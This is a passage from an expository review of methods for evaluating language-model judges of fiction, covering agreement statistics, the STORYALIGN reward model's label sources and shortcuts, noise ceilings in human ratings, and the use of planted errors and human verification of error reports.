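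The task may also have been easy. With GPT-4.1 as writer and judge, PLOTTER's scripts won 87% of comparisons on the first four dimensions, and 56% of comparisons on premise fidelity were ties. A rater who recognised PLOTTER's scripts by their style, always preferred them on the first four dimensions and always declared a tie on fidelity would match 81% of the judge's verdicts without assessing any plot. If the study recorded each verdict as first script, second script or tie, this rater's kappa with the judge would be about 0.69. High agreement on such lopsided comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the judge could tell apart two systems of similar quality.

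Agreement also depends on which people the judge is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* compares one model's scores for 1,600 news summaries with ratings from two human panels. The correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowd workers. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd workers' ratings no better than the model's scores did. Increasing the model's size 64-fold raised its correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but hardly changed its correlation with the crowd workers.

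### Training a judge on story preferences

In *STORYALIGN*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge specifically for stories. Their test contains 1,133 premises with four stories each, and the judge has to pick the best of the four, so random choices would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o, the best existing judge they tested, was right 66.3% of the time. Their own much smaller model, StoryReward-Qwen, was right 75.0% of the time.

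The correct answers come from three procedures:

| Premises | How the team determined the best story |
|---|---|
| 509 | They assumed it was the human-written one, and annotators confirmed this |
| 394 | Four language models ranked the stories, and annotators checked the order |
| 230 | Annotators judged the stories themselves |

Only a fifth of the answers therefore come from people who weren't shown a suggested answer. For the 394 premises, the annotators kept the models' order whenever they couldn't decide. A judge that ranks the way the four models do will do well on these premises, even if readers would rank them differently.

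On the 509 premises, a program could get a perfect score just by recognising human writing. StoryReward-Qwen may partly do this, since about 30,000 of its roughly 100,000 training pairs rank a human-written story above a model's rewriting of it. The stories it selects also vary in sentence length even more than the correct answers do, and Xia and colleagues suspect that it treats this trait of human prose as a sign of quality. Another judge, using Chhun and colleagues' scoring method, was right 94% of the time when models had written all the stories, but only 54% of the time when the best story was human-written.

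The model also learned different things from different training data. In about 6,000 training pairs, the story with more readers counted as the better one. Replacing these pairs with other data raised accuracy from 77.5% to 82.3% on the premises where coherence mattered most, but lowered it from 78.8% to 70.4% on those where creativity mattered most. Replacing instead the pairs that contained the model's rewritings, many of which had deliberate flaws such as a spoiled ending, lowered accuracy on the coherence premises to 73.4%. There are only 265 coherence premises, so each change in accuracy on them amounts to about a dozen answers. Still, it makes sense that a judge would learn more about coherence from damaged plots than from popularity.

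The best evidence for StoryReward comes from a separate test in which one model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two annotators ranked the stories independently, and a third settled disagreements. They ranked StoryReward's pick below a rival judge's pick in fewer than 30% of cases. Recognising human authorship could not have helped StoryReward, because a model wrote every story.

### When agreement with people is the wrong test

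Noise in human ratings limits how closely any judge can agree with them. If the average of several ratings has reliability *R*, even a judge that measured each story's true quality perfectly would correlate with that average at only about √*R*. For coherence in HANNA, *R* is 0.29, so the limit is about 0.54. Part of the models' poor story-level agreement with human raters is therefore due to noise in the ratings.

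A model trained on enough human ratings can average out errors that vary at random, much as a larger panel does, but it can't average out errors that the raters share. If hurried readers never notice contradictions between distant chapters, they will give high ratings to stories that contain them, and a model trained on those ratings will learn to ignore them too. The model would then look accurate when tested against more ratings by hurried readers.

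The opposite problem arises when a judge detects more than people do. Suppose a long story has 10 real contradictions and the human panel finds 4. One judge reports only those 4. Another reports 9 real contradictions, including the panel's 4, and one false alarm. Measured against the panel, the first judge has a precision and recall of 100%, while the second has a precision of only 40%. Yet the second judge is far better, with 90% precision and recall when scored against all 10 real contradictions.

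*When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as judges to find contradictions in interactive stories, which continue in response to a player's choices. To report a contradiction, a judge has to identify the earlier fact and the later claim, explain why both can't be true, and confirm that no event in between reconciles them. People labelled 120 stories without seeing the judges' reports, and the majority verdict of three judges matched their labels with an accuracy of 85.7%. But if the judges found a real contradiction that people had missed, it would count as the judges' mistake. Showing people the disputed passages afterwards would reveal how often that happened.

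A second model is not a reliable check on the first. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed with the users on 22 of 23 pairs of systems, and both were wrong about the same pair.

Planted errors make it possible to test a judge without relying on another rater's verdicts, but they measure only recall. People can find out how many of a judge's reports are correct by checking the evidence it quotes. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) describes such a check on stories of up to 100 pages. For a sample of faults reported by two model judges, the team read the relevant part of the story and decided whether the text supported the complaint. This takes much less time than searching a whole story for errors, and a judge can get credit for faults that people had missed. But the checkers may miss an explanation in another chapter, and the judge's argument may sway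 them. Mixing in deliberately false reports would show how easily they are persuaded.

Having people check a judge's error reports measures its precision but not its recall, so it works best together with planted errors. If people uphold 150 of a judge's 200 reports, and the judge finds 80% of the errors planted in the same stories, the stories contain about 188 natural errors (150 / 0.8). The true number is probably higher, because natural errors are harder to find than planted ones. A researcher comparing two writing systems would need to plant errors in stories from both, since the judge may miss more errors in one system's prose than in the other's.
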